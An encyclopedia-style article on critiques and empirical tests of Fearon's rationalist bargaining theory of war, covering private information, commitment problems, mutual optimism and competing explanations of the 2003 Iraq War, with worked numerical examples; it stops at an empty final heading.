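# Critiques and empirical tests of the bargaining theory of war

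## What does Fearon's theory say causes war?

The bargaining theory of war, now standard in the study of international relations, holds that war is a failure to reach a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Most later work starts from the version the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), whose title is why the theory is also called the rationalist theory of war. A state is "rational" in this narrow sense if it weighs the odds and the costs and chooses what it expects to serve it best.

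Older explanations of war focused on what the attacker wanted. Germany wanted an empire, or Saddam Hussein wanted territory and prestige, and the prize was worth fighting for. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, call the move away from this view a change of paradigm, and they point to the field's textbooks as confirmation (the one they cite is a book Lake co-wrote). The newer question is why some disputes lead to war, since a motive explains why two states are in dispute, but most states in dispute do not fight.

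War is puzzling because both sides lose soldiers and money by fighting. Suppose two states fight over a province and the winner ends up with two thirds of it. Both would have been better off agreeing to that division beforehand, because they would have avoided those losses. This is true even if the winner thinks the war was well worth it, since it could have had the same gain without fighting. Showing that a state expected to gain more than it would lose therefore does not explain why it went to war. It shows only that war looked better than the status quo, but the comparison that matters is between war and the best deal on offer.

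Fearon makes a similar complaint about "anarchy", the term in international relations for the absence of any government above states. Under anarchy nothing stops a state from using force, but that does not by itself explain why two states would settle a dispute by fighting when fighting destroys lives and wealth.

### The bargaining range

Fearon makes the point with a sum of money. Two states have to divide $100. If they agree on a split, they keep what they agreed. Either can instead go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is then worth half of $100, less $20, or $30 to each side. That figure is a state's reservation price, the least it will accept rather than fight. Any split from $30/$70 to $70/$30 is at least as good as war for both, and these splits make up the bargaining range. (Fearon's own figures run from $31 to $69, because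 he counts only deals that are strictly better than war.)

The range is $40 wide, which equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting. In general, if A would win with probability p, and a and b are the costs of war to A and B as shares of the prize, then A will accept any share above p − a, and B will concede any share up to p + b. The range is a + b wide, so it exists whenever war costs anything. Because these costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, two states that care little about it have high costs even if the fighting would be light.

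Changing the odds moves the range without shrinking it. If A would win four times out of five, A's share has to be between $60 and $100, which is still a $40 range. A stronger state should get more, but its strength gives nobody a reason to fight. This means that neither an even balance of power nor a lopsided one causes war by itself, which many people find the least intuitive part of the theory.

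The result rests on three assumptions. First, both sides know that there is a single true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, states are risk-neutral or risk-averse, meaning that they like a certain half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon likens a leader who prefers the gamble to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, though he allows that Hitler may have been one. Third, the prize is divisible. An indivisible stake, such as which prince takes a throne, could in principle leave no deal inside the bargaining range. Fearon considers this a minor cause of war because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns, and where they cannot, he thinks the reason is usually domestic politics.

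Powell later argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the bargaining range exists even without the assumption about risk. War is like a lottery in which both sides suffer losses from fighting. Both would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds and no fighting, provided that the loser could be relied on to honor the result.

If there is always a range of deals that both sides prefer to war, rational sides will fight only if some obstacle prevents them from finding or keeping such a deal. Fearon thinks two obstacles matter: private information and commitment problems.

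### Private information and the incentive to bluff

If each side in the $100 example is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars usually begin with such a disagreement about relative strength. Fearon asks how rational leaders could come to disagree. The cause could be national conceit, or the complexity of war, which can lead competent analysts to different forecasts from the same facts. Fearon excludes both from a strictly rationalist theory because he assumes that rational actors start from the same beliefs, which economists call a common prior, and so differ only when their information differs. That leaves private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and its opponent does not.

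Leaders who agree about who would win can still go to war, because they may misjudge each other's resolve, a state's willingness to bear the costs of war for what is in dispute. Suppose the odds are even, war costs A $20 as before, and A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand. A knows only that war is equally likely to cost B $5 or $45, so B's reservation price is $45 or $5 respectively. If A demands $55, B gives in either way. If A demands $95, a B with high costs gives in and a B with low costs fights, and fighting is worth $30 to A. The average of $95 and $30 is $62.50, which is more than the certain $55, so A makes the larger demand and accepts an even chance of war. Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off. If war comes, both sides would have been better off with a deal that gave A between $30 and $55, even though A's demand was its best choice given what it knew.

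Private information about B's costs is still not a full explanation, because B could tell A what its costs are, and both would gain if A believed it. But B wants a good deal as well as peace. If A softened its demand on hearing that B's costs are low, a B with high costs would also claim low costs and collect $45 instead of $5. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the statement. Fearon proves that in this kind of game, as long as A does not choose among demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Game theorists call such costless statements cheap talk.

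Fearon's main illustration is July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia could not accept military action by Austria-Hungary against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." German leaders knew that Russia would say such things whether or not it meant to fight.

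The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows the same difficulty with military strength. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win and made few concessions. Japan's chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once, and Japan had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region than Russia had on Japan's. Japan could hardly share what it knew, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Fearon chose both cases to show that the mechanism is plausible, so they are weak tests of how often it operates.

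A state can make its word more believable through costly signals, such as mobilising troops, building weapons, signing an alliance, stationing soldiers abroad or committing itself so publicly at home that its leaders would suffer for backing down. But a signal is informative only if a less resolved state would be reluctant to send it, and the actions that best meet this condition create a real danger of war. Costly signals therefore do not remove the risk of war, and Fearon notes that they can increase it.

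Later models have qualified Fearon's result about cheap talk. His proof covers a single demand and a single reply, but real diplomacy involves more moves. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) gives a threatened state options besides backing down or standing firm, such as finding new allies or arming. In that setting, plain diplomatic statements can change an adversary's beliefs.

### Commitment problems

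The other obstacle, the commitment problem, can cause war even between states that know everything about each other. In a commitment problem, a settlement both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon's most important case is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to grow weaker relative to its opponent and prefers to fight now. His model has infinitely many periods, but two are enough to show how preventive war arises.

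Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. A war costs each side 10, and a war in the first period decides who gets the prize in both. A would win with probability 0.8 now but only 0.2 later. If A fights now, it expects 0.8 of 200, less 10, which is 150. B expects 0.2 of 200, less 10, which is 30. Their combined expected payoff is 180, which is 20 less than they could share in peace. A peaceful 160/40 split would leave each side 10 better off than war.

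B can give A at most the whole 100 in the first period. In the second period B is stronger, and war would be worth 70 to it (0.8 of 100, minus 10). B will not settle for less than 70, so A can count on at most 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to A, which is less than the 150 it would get from war, so A fights.

The 160/40 split fails for the same reason. Even if B hands over everything in the first period, it must give A another 60 in the second and keep 40. By then B can get 70 by fighting, and no court can enforce its promise. A can foresee this, so it doesn't believe the offer, even if B is sincere when making it. B therefore ends up with 30, though it would have preferred the 40.

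Neither side in this example is greedy or mistaken. Fearon argues that A, the declining state, attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once B has grown strong, not because it fears that B will attack later. He sees some of this motive in 1914, when German and Austrian leaders expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks the preventive motive made Berlin more willing to risk war, but he does not think it caused the war alone.

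With these numbers, the shift in power causes war only if A's later chance of winning falls below 0.4. Above that, B can credibly promise to leave A enough to avoid war. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the value of war to B rises by 40, from 30 to 70, while the surplus is only 20. A rising state can therefore have reason to give up part of its coming strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this.

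He describes two other commitment problems. One comes from the advantage of striking first. In the $100 example, suppose war costs each side $20 and whichever side attacks first wins four times out of five. Each side would need at least $60 to refrain from attacking, but there is only $100 to share. Both would do better with an even split than with a war in which they attacked at the same moment, but neither could trust the other to stick to the split. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often so large. He finds it more plausible that they narrow the bargaining range and make other problems worse.

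The other mechanism arises when the disputed good is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon acknowledges that this mechanism would not lead to war if land could change hands in pieces so small that each barely changed the odds of victory, because the two sides could then keep adjusting the division.

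### What Fearon set aside

Fearon opens his article with three explanations for why costly wars recur. First, leaders may be irrational, and neglect the costs of war or misjudge how their actions will turn out. Second, rational leaders may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Political scientists call this gap between the interests of leaders and those of their country an agency problem. Third, even unified, rational states may have reasons to fight. Fearon pursues only the third explanation, but he does not refute the other two. He calls mechanisms of the second kind "very important empirically" and leaves them out because he wants to understand the third kind first.

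Fearon gives some evidence against his own mechanism. If private information about military strength often mattered, a leader who met unexpected firmness in a crisis should conclude that the other side was stronger than he had thought, and lower his estimate of his chance of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. He suggests that disagreements about strength may come more from bounded rationality, people's limited ability to work through complex problems, than from military secrets.

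A critic of the theory can therefore be asking whether its conclusions follow from its assumptions, whether those assumptions are true of real leaders, or whether private information and commitment problems account for the wars that have actually happened. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, because a valid proof can rest on false assumptions and a mechanism that is possible in a model may be rare in history. Scholars have disputed the theory on all three. Even its logic is contested. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar defend the claim that rational states can fight because both are optimistic about winning, which other game theorists had disputed.

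Fearon conceded in advance that his theory's general conditions cannot explain why one dispute ended in war and another did not. States always have secrets, and there is never a world government to enforce their agreements. He answered that the mechanisms have to be specified first, and that factors that vary, such as the size of a shift in power or the cost of fighting, can then explain the difference.

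## Can private information explain why some crises become wars and others do not?

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that where private information causes war, researchers will find no factor that separates the disputes that end in war from those that don't. (An error term is the part of a statistical model that holds whatever the measured variables leave unexplained.) Gartzke thinks private information is the main reason rational states fight, and that this is why nobody can predict which crises will end in war.

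### Why the difference might be chance

Private information and a motive to bluff cannot lead to war every time. If they did, any state that preferred to settle would gain by revealing how weak or unwilling to fight it was, and the uncertainty would disappear. Some crises with these features therefore end peacefully, and the theory needs another factor to explain why others become wars. War happens when a state underestimates its opponent's reservation price and demands too much, but not when it guesses right or overestimates. The additional factor would therefore have to make some states underestimate and others overestimate.

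Suppose newly installed governments hold out for more than older ones. If their opponents know this, they offer new governments more, which changes the terms of settlements without changing the chance of war. If their opponents don't know it, they can't adjust their offers to it. But they can't keep missing the pattern in crisis after crisis, because their beliefs would then be wrong on average, and Gartzke assumes that rational beliefs are right on average. The only errors left are those peculiar to each case. He compares a state to an archer who has learned to allow for the usual conditions but still misses slightly, in a direction nobody can predict.

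Gartzke also draws on poker, where players bet only because the cards have been shuffled. States may create this kind of uncertainty themselves. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* presents models in which two states that start with no private information choose how much to arm before they bargain. Each has reason to keep the other guessing about the amount, even though this creates a risk of war.

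If Gartzke is right, researchers can predict peace much better than war. Most pairs of states have no quarrel worth fighting over, or no means of fighting, so a statistical study can look impressive just by identifying these pairs. But states that are able and willing to fight, and unsure about each other, should "fight about as often as they do not." Gartzke did allow that some pairs of states may be better than others at signalling resolve, and that researchers should find those pairs fighting less often.

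Gartzke was more pessimistic about case studies. Under Fearon's theory, the same conditions can end in peace as easily as in war. Finding those conditions before a war therefore does not show that they were enough to produce it, and finding them without a war does not refute the theory. Gartzke concluded that even a series of contrary cases could not refute a rationalist theory of war, and that only a large sample containing both wars and peaceful crises could test one.

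### The error in Gartzke's proof

Gartzke supported the argument with a version of Fearon's $100 example. Each side has an even chance of winning, and war costs A $20. A doesn't know B's cost, only that it is equally likely to be anything from zero to C, where C is at most $50. A makes one demand, d, and B fights if accepting would leave it worse off than war. B expects $50 minus its cost from war, so it fights whenever its cost is below d − 50. Gartzke had A demand 50 + C/2, the most that an opponent with the average cost, C/2, would accept. Half of all possible opponents have lower costs than that and fight, so the probability of war is one half whatever C is.

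But Coletta and Gartzke (2003) showed in a correction, *Testing War in the Error Term*, that this is not A's best demand. A also has to consider its own cost of war, because asking for slightly too much leads to war, while asking for slightly too little loses it only a few dollars. Take C = 50, so that Gartzke's A demands $75. Cutting the demand by a dollar costs A that dollar half the time, or 50 cents on average. It also lowers the chance of war by two percentage points, which saves A about 90 cents on average, since a war would leave it with $30 instead of $75. A should keep cutting its demand until the two effects balance, at $65.

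If A demands d, the chance of war is (d − 50)/C, and A's expected payoff is 30 times that chance plus d times the chance of peace. The payoff is highest at d = 40 + C/2, which makes the chance of war 1/2 − 10/C. With C = 50, A does best by demanding $65, which gives it an expected payoff of $54.50 and a 30 percent chance of war. Demanding $75 would lower the expected payoff to $52.50 and raise the chance of war to 50 percent.

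The proposed test does not work without the 50 percent benchmark. A researcher who found that a third of dangerous crises ended in war could not tell whether this counted for or against the theory without knowing A's cost and the spread of B's possible costs. If war cost A $40 instead of $20, the chance of war in the example would be 10 percent. If A's cost were $20 and C were $20 or less, A would demand only $50 and there would be no war, even though B's cost would still be secret.

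The correction also undermines Gartzke's premise that anything both sides know should affect only the terms of the deal, though the 2003 article does not emphasize this. In the example, both sides know A's cost of war, yet it also affects the chance of war, because a state with more to lose takes fewer risks. Crises that end in war can therefore differ visibly and systematically from crises that don't, as Fearon had hoped. Coletta and Gartzke are less hopeful about finding these differences. Democracies, for example, might have higher costs of war than other states, but their opponents' likely costs might differ too, and a researcher who could measure neither would not know what to expect.

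Single wars do stay unpredictable for A. It cannot distinguish an opponent with a cost of $14, which will fight, from one with a cost of $16, which will not, and a researcher who knows only what A knows can do no better than the 30 percent. B is in a different position. It knows its own cost and can work out what A will demand, so in this example it can see the war coming. (If both sides had secrets, neither could.)

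### Testing the information explanation

A historian who later reads B's papers may therefore learn what A could not have known. Gartzke allows for this but warns against the temptation to infer a state's resolve from the fact that it fought, which makes the explanation circular. Documents from before the war avoid this problem. For example, Jagow's letter of July 1914 dismissed Russia's warnings in advance, which is evidence for Fearon's mechanism whether or not war was bound to follow. In an introduction to a symposium on the Russo-Ukrainian War, Wolford argues that one advantage of the bargaining framework is that it helps researchers identify and rule out mechanisms in historical cases. This aim is more modest than showing that a mechanism reliably produces war, and Gartzke's argument does not refute it.

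Large-sample studies have a different difficulty. Researchers cannot directly measure what one government does not know about another, so they use proxies. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, uses relative power. He argues that states have the most private information when they are close to equal in strength, and finds that militarized conflict is more likely between such states. The result fits the theory, but a commitment problem could produce the same pattern, because when two states are roughly equal, one may be rising and about to overtake the other.

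Secret alliances are a better stand-in for private information, since a state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent thinks. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used them in a 2016 article. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they found that mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do well in a war, is a significant factor in conflict. One reason for caution is that states might sign secret alliances because they already expect to fight.

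In *Empirically Assessing the Bargaining Theory of War* (2017), Gartzke and Paul Poast judged that the theory still largely lacked systematic tests, and that scholars had adopted it more for its logic than for its empirical record. How to measure uncertainty was still an open question.

### Can both sides rationally expect to win?

Some game theorists think mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that if both sides are willing to fight, each should take the other's willingness as evidence that its own chances of winning are worse than it thought.

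They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats three of the numbers Bob could have and loses to only two. But Bob reasons the same way and will not play with less than a 4, so if he agrees to play, Alice's 4 can at best tie. So she should play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out and does the same, so a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only a 6 against a 6, where they would tie and both pay the fee, so they never play.

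Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for states. If two states have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that they are about to fight, they cannot both rationally expect to do better by fighting than by settling, because their chances of victory must add up to one and fighting is costly. The result holds even if leaders ignore some unwelcome news. But it assumes that either state can always get a settlement, even when its opponent has chosen to stand firm, and that the terms do not depend on how the two have behaved in the crisis.

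Slantchev and Tarar think this assumption alone rules out war. In their model, which makes the same assumption, a state content with the status quo can always prevent war by continuing to negotiate. War never happens and the status quo never changes, even when both sides have complete information and the discontented state would do better by fighting. Neither side is too optimistic in that case, so the absence of war can't show whether optimism causes war.

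Without that power, private information about strength leads to war in much the same way as private information about costs. Suppose war over $100 costs each side $10, and B would win a quarter of the time if it is weak or three quarters of the time if it is strong, but only B knows which it is. A can offer B $65, which B accepts either way, or $15, which B accepts only if it is weak. A does better with the smaller offer unless it thinks B is more than about 71 percent likely to be strong. War therefore happens only if A is optimistic enough to make the smaller offer and B is strong, which gives B good reason to be optimistic too.

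Fey and Ramsay had considered this kind of case and denied that it counts as mutual optimism. Once B has rejected $15, A knows that B is strong and would rather offer $65 than fight, but in the model A cannot make a new offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if B could have three or more levels of strength, A may still be optimistic after a rejection. The disagreement is partly about how to define mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar have the better case on whether private information about strength can lead rational states to war, because few governments can force a settlement on an opponent that would rather fight.

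In the dice game, Alice lowers her estimate of her chances when she sees that Bob is willing to play, but Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader doing this when an opponent stood firm. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, offers an explanation that does not assume leaders are foolish. A state may be willing to fight because it has good information about the military balance, or because it is so resolved that it will fight against poor odds. Its opponent cannot tell which, and so learns little about the balance from that willingness. When Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. Debs argues that Russian officials probably lacked confidence in victory but were resolved enough to prefer war anyway.

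### Experts who disagree about the same facts

Fey and Ramsay's proof, like Fearon's account of private information, relies on the common prior, which implies that rational leaders with the same information would agree. Jonathan Kirshner rejected this in a 2000 article and again in his book *An Unwritten Future* (2022). In *Classical Realism in World Politics* (2023), a summary of the book, he calls the premise "utterly implausible." He argues that thoughtful, dispassionate experts routinely give very different odds when looking at the same rich body of facts, because they hold different theories of how the world works, often without spelling them out. In *Classical Realism is not 'Everything, Everywhere, All at Once'* (2024), he adds that experience doesn't weed out the bad theories, because there are few wars to learn from and they are complicated and unlike one another.

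His other objection is that leaders deciding whether to go to war face uncertainty rather than risk. Rolling two dice involves risk, because nobody knows what they will show but anyone can calculate the chance of a five. Leaders have no such odds to work from and cannot even list everything that might happen.

Kirshner traces the mistake to rational expectations, a theory in macroeconomics whose actors all share the same, essentially correct model of the economy. This describes Gartzke better than it describes Fearon. Gartzke says openly that rational states must have beliefs that are right on average, and his case for randomness depends on it. If leaders hold different theories, their errors can follow a pattern, and a researcher might find out which theories make governments overconfident. (Kirshner himself doubts that anyone can predict leaders' choices, so he and Gartzke reach similar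 conclusions from opposite premises.)

Fearon had acknowledged such disagreement among competent analysts but set it aside as bounded rationality. So he and Kirshner disagree largely about whether such analysts count as fully rational, and a result by Fey and Ramsay suggests that this distinction matters less than it seems. They show that any game in which players share a prior but process information imperfectly is strategically equivalent to one in which fully rational players start from different priors, and vice versa. They call the choice between the two largely a matter of taste, but they prefer imperfect processing because a model that simply gives leaders different starting beliefs does not explain where those beliefs came from.

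Dropping the assumption of a common prior makes war possible. Fey and Ramsay cite a 2004 model by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam in which war can follow from different priors. Fearon's example, in which two sides divide $100 and war costs each of them $20, shows how large the disagreement has to be. If both sides think they have a 60 percent chance of winning, each wants at least $40, which leaves room for a deal. If both put their chances at 75 percent, each wants at least $55, and no division satisfies them. The room for a deal disappears once the two estimates add up to more than 140 percent, because the sides' combined optimism then outweighs the combined cost of fighting. Experts with different theories can also disagree in a way that makes both sides pessimistic, and a deal is then easier to reach.

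Kirshner has therefore seriously amended Fearon's theory by adding a cause of bargaining failure, but Fearon's starting point, that some settlement would have been better for both sides than war, still holds. Kirshner does undermine the claim that reasonable leaders can disagree about the odds only if one of them has a secret. This matters for preventing wars because letting governments verify each other's strength might resolve disagreements caused by secrets, while governments with different theories of war could share all their information and still disagree.

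The point about uncertainty is harder for the theory to accommodate, because Fearon assumes a true probability of victory, and a leader who cannot estimate the odds of winning has no clear reservation price. But not knowing the odds is not itself a reason to fight. A leader who dislikes gambling at known odds may well dislike unknown odds even more, and would then give up more to avoid war.

Krasner (2024), a fellow realist, agrees with most of Kirshner's book in *Do We Learn Anything from Kirshner?*, the main published reply from a realist. He does not defend Fearon, but he complains that Kirshner "does not help us." If a country's cohesion matters as much as Kirshner says, scholars need to know when a country will be cohesive. Kirshner concedes that he has no theory of this, and says that his approach is meant to identify the likely range of consequences of a choice, not to predict with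 certainty. A similar gap weakens his explanation of war. Without some account of which leaders hold which theories, anyone can say after a war that the two sides saw the world differently. Krasner and Kirshner themselves disagree about the same facts. They argued over the invasion of Iraq before it began, and two decades later Kirshner thinks it was obviously foolish at the time, while Krasner thinks that what scholars then knew about democracy gave good reason to expect success.

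## Does the theory explain the Iraq War, or did misperception and domestic politics cause it?

When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, its government said it had to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons). Iraq turned out to have none, and no consistent program to make them. Both countries would have avoided the war under a deal in which Iraq stayed disarmed, as it already was, and the United States did not invade. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) asked whether the theory could explain why the two governments did not reach such a deal. He had often defended rationalist theories, but he concluded that this one explains only part of what went wrong.

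### Lake's assessment

Lake credits the theory with treating the war as an interaction between two governments, each responding to what it expected of the other. He also agrees there was a real commitment problem, because Iraq could not credibly promise never to develop WMD or share them with terrorists. According to Butt's *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019), Lake saw the weapons as one reason bargaining failed, and thought the underlying dispute was over which country would dominate the Persian Gulf.

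But many governments cannot make such promises credibly, and the United States did not invade them. Lake therefore looked for causes the theory leaves out. One was the Bush administration's prior belief that Saddam was uniquely evil, so no promise from him could reassure it. In a 2013 post on The Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, Lake added that the administration was convinced Iraq was developing WMD. The Clinton administration had not shared this conviction, and bargaining theory does not explain the difference.

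Saddam's behavior was also puzzling. He obscured the state of his weapons programs throughout the 1990s and even after UN inspectors returned in late 2002, when an American attack was plainly coming. Lake argues that Saddam wanted Iran and Iraq's Shia majority, which might rebel, to keep suspecting that he had weapons, and that he could not reassure Washington without also reassuring them. The standard model has only two players, so it cannot represent this problem.

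Lake attributes the false beliefs on both sides to self-deception and does not think that secrets were an important obstacle. Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programs, and Saddam failed to assess how determined the Americans were. Washington also judged the war's likely success by whether it would remove Saddam, without considering the anarchy that might follow or the cost of governing Iraq. Lake suspects that this omission was deliberate, since a realistic estimate would have reduced public support for the war.

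The last cause Lake says the theory omits is domestic interest groups. Butt doubts that the oil and Israel lobbies, the two most often blamed, caused the war. Officials such as Vice President Dick Cheney did not need to be persuaded, and the United States later let even Chinese and Russian companies have Iraqi oil contracts. This is good evidence that lobbies did not force a reluctant administration to fight, though they could still have helped it win support for the war.

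Lake concluded that scholars need a behavioral theory of war. According to the summary in International Security (2010), this theory would keep the strategic interaction between states but add the biases of their leaders. Michael McKoy challenged Lake's article in an exchange the journal published as *Correspondence* (2011).

### When a state chooses to arm

Debs and Monteiro think that a rationalist theory can explain the war if it allows for states that choose to arm. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the shift in power simply happens, as when one economy grows faster than another. A weapons program is instead an endogenous power shift, meaning one that results from a state's own choice, and an opponent may find out about it before the weapon is ready.

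The earlier example of preventive war, with a prize of 100 in each of two periods and war costs of 10 a side, shows why this matters. Suppose that A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in the second period only if B builds a weapon in the first. If A sees B building, it attacks, because war is still worth 150 to A, while peace with an armed B is worth at most 130. B then gets 30, less the cost of the weapon. If B does not build, A can keep the peace by giving B 20 in the first period and 10 in the second, which also adds up to 30. B therefore has no reason to build, and there is no war.

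Now suppose A cannot see what B is doing. If A offers the same terms, B can take its 20, build in secret and get 70 in the second period, for a total of 90. B gains by building if the weapon costs less than 60. If A doesn't attack, it gets 170 if B is not building and 110 if B is. Attacking gets A 150, so A should attack if it thinks the chance that B is building is more than one in three.

Neither side can settle on one course of action. If B always built, A would always attack, but if A always attacked, B would not waste money on a weapon. When the weapon costs 30, in equilibrium B builds a third of the time and A attacks half the time, so two thirds of A's attacks come when B is not building. Debs and Monteiro call such wars "mistaken" and count Iraq as one.

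The one-in-three threshold is 20, the amount the two sides would waste by fighting, divided by 60, the amount A would lose to a secretly armed B. An attack is therefore more likely if fighting would waste little or if the shift in power would be large. Debs and Monteiro argue that Iraq met both conditions. The United States had won easily in 1991 and expected to do so again, and a nuclear-armed Iraq would have been almost immune to attack.

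Debs and Monteiro attribute the timing of the war to the terrorist attacks of September 2001, which shook officials' trust that intelligence agencies would detect threats in time. Officials also began to fear that Iraq would give a nuclear weapon to terrorists, although Debs and Monteiro call the intelligence behind this fear flimsy. They link the invasion to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Cheney, under which the government should treat an unlikely but disastrous threat as certain. By the arithmetic above, a one percent chance justifies war only if the potential loss is at least a hundred times what the fighting would waste.

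North Korea did have a nuclear program, but it could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. Nuclear weapons would also have made less difference, because Washington already had few options against it. In the example, if A's losses from war were 60 instead of 10, A would get 100 by attacking and at least 110 by letting B arm, so it would not attack even if it were certain that B was building. The severity of commitment and information problems therefore varies, which answers Lake's objection that they are always present.

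The model also shows how much Lake's point about governing Iraq matters. If A's true cost of war were 40 instead of 10, A should attack only if it put the chance that B was building above five in six. Debs and Monteiro take the administration's estimates as given and acknowledge that their theory cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. Erik Voeten pointed out in Washington Monthly that, under the same theory, an administration with different values might rationally have stayed out.

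### What Washington believed

Lake replied that the model depends on doubt, but everyone in the administration was sure that Iraq was developing WMD. He argued that the administration therefore acted as if it had full information, even though the information was wrong. Debs and Monteiro answered in *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013) that officials were not certain Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or be sure of catching a later attempt in time.

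Butt's account of the intelligence partly supports Debs and Monteiro. In early 2002, American and British agencies thought Iraq was contained but were not certain that it had fully disarmed. But the agencies' views are not evidence of what the president and his advisers believed. Butt objects that Debs and Monteiro rely on four statements by officials, three made in public while the administration was trying to win support for the war and one from a memoir. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, reports that from early 2001, before the September attacks, Bush and his top officials were determined to bring about regime change in Iraq. That makes it harder to believe that weapons were the whole motive. The attacks may still explain the timing, because officials who wanted Saddam gone had not yet decided to invade.

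Debs and Monteiro grant that misperception occurred but deny that it was a cause of the war, because their model can produce the war without it. But even if doubt alone could have led a rational government to invade, the actual government may have invaded because it misjudged the costs. To show that misperception made no difference, they would need evidence that a better-informed administration would also have invaded. They acknowledge that scholars still disagree about whether Al Gore would have done so.

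The theory's defenders are more persuasive about method. They ask critics to say which biases matter and which other wars those biases explain, because a theory that allows for any kind of mistake by states can fit every war without predicting any.

### Would coming clean have saved Saddam?

Lake thought Saddam had every incentive to be open about his weapons programs by late 2002. By mid-February 2003, 100,000 American troops had arrived in Kuwait, and Spaniel argues that Saddam then became open. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, later recalled that Iraqi officials became almost frantic in their efforts to supply material. Washington invaded anyway, so Spaniel concludes that imperfect information did not cause the war. Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix's reports at the time were ambiguous, and that even if Washington had known Iraq had no program in March 2003, it could still have feared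 that it would fail to detect a future one.

Spaniel's point about inspections is harder to answer. Inspectors gather information, but they also make building a weapon more expensive by closing off the easiest places to build one. In the example, B has no reason to build if doing so would cost more than 60, even if A cannot see what B is doing. Debs and Monteiro welcome the point as a subject for further work, but it weakens their explanation, since inspectors were working in Iraq shortly before the invasion.

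American forces captured many of Saddam's records, including recordings of his meetings. *The Duck of Minerva* debate made little use of them, but the book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* draws on them and reports no new evidence that he was bluffing to deter Iran or domestic rebels. Saddam seems instead to have feared that any new admission would bring more punishment. Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons after the 1991 war and admitted only to what it thought the inspectors already knew. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. By 1998 the Clinton administration had made clear that sanctions would remain as long as he was in power.

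These records suggest a commitment problem on the American side, since the United States could not credibly promise to reward Iraq for complying. That explains Saddam's secrecy better than Lake's account does, and it requires only the two players of the standard model. Lake's account also has an internal tension, because openness would not have saved Saddam if the Bush administration's beliefs about him were as fixed as Lake says. The chapter does accept that American officials misperceived Iraq, so Lake's case for self-deception is stronger for Washington than for Baghdad.

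Butt goes further, arguing that nothing Saddam could have offered would have prevented the war. In his view, the September 11 attacks damaged America's reputation as a power nobody dared challenge. Only the defeat of a defiant enemy could restore it, and Afghanistan was too small a victory. If so, the war offered a benefit that no settlement could. In Fearon's $100 example, suppose A also gains $50 in reputation by fighting. War is then worth $80 to A, but B will concede at most $70. This case falls outside Fearon's proof, which assumes that fighting is a net loss. Butt says a firm explanation will probably have to wait for the archives.

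### When peace costs too much

In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) attributes the war to the cost of peace. Fearon's model treats peace as free, but rivals at peace may spend heavily on deterring each other. In the $100 example, war is worth $30 to each side. If keeping the peace would cost them $50 between them, the remaining $50 is not enough to give each side $30, so they fight even if neither has secrets and no shift in power is coming.

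Coe argues that the Iraq War arose from the costs of maintaining the balance of power between the United States and Iraq after 1991. Defeating Saddam would have ended the need for this spending. He uses similar reasoning to explain the civil conflicts in Iraq after the Gulf War, where he blames the costs of international sanctions, and the American War of Independence, where he blames the damage done by British exactions.

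This account has the advantage of not depending on what Washington believed about WMD, but it does depend on what Washington expected the war to cost, so Lake's criticism about governing Iraq applies here too. Coe also has to explain why the two sides could not agree to spend less on arms. He attributes these costs to commitment problems and private information, and argues that states go to war when it is the most cost-effective of several wasteful options. His argument is therefore best understood as an addition to Fearon's two mechanisms that explains why the failure to reach a deal leads to war rather than a long armed peace.

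### Leaders who gain from war

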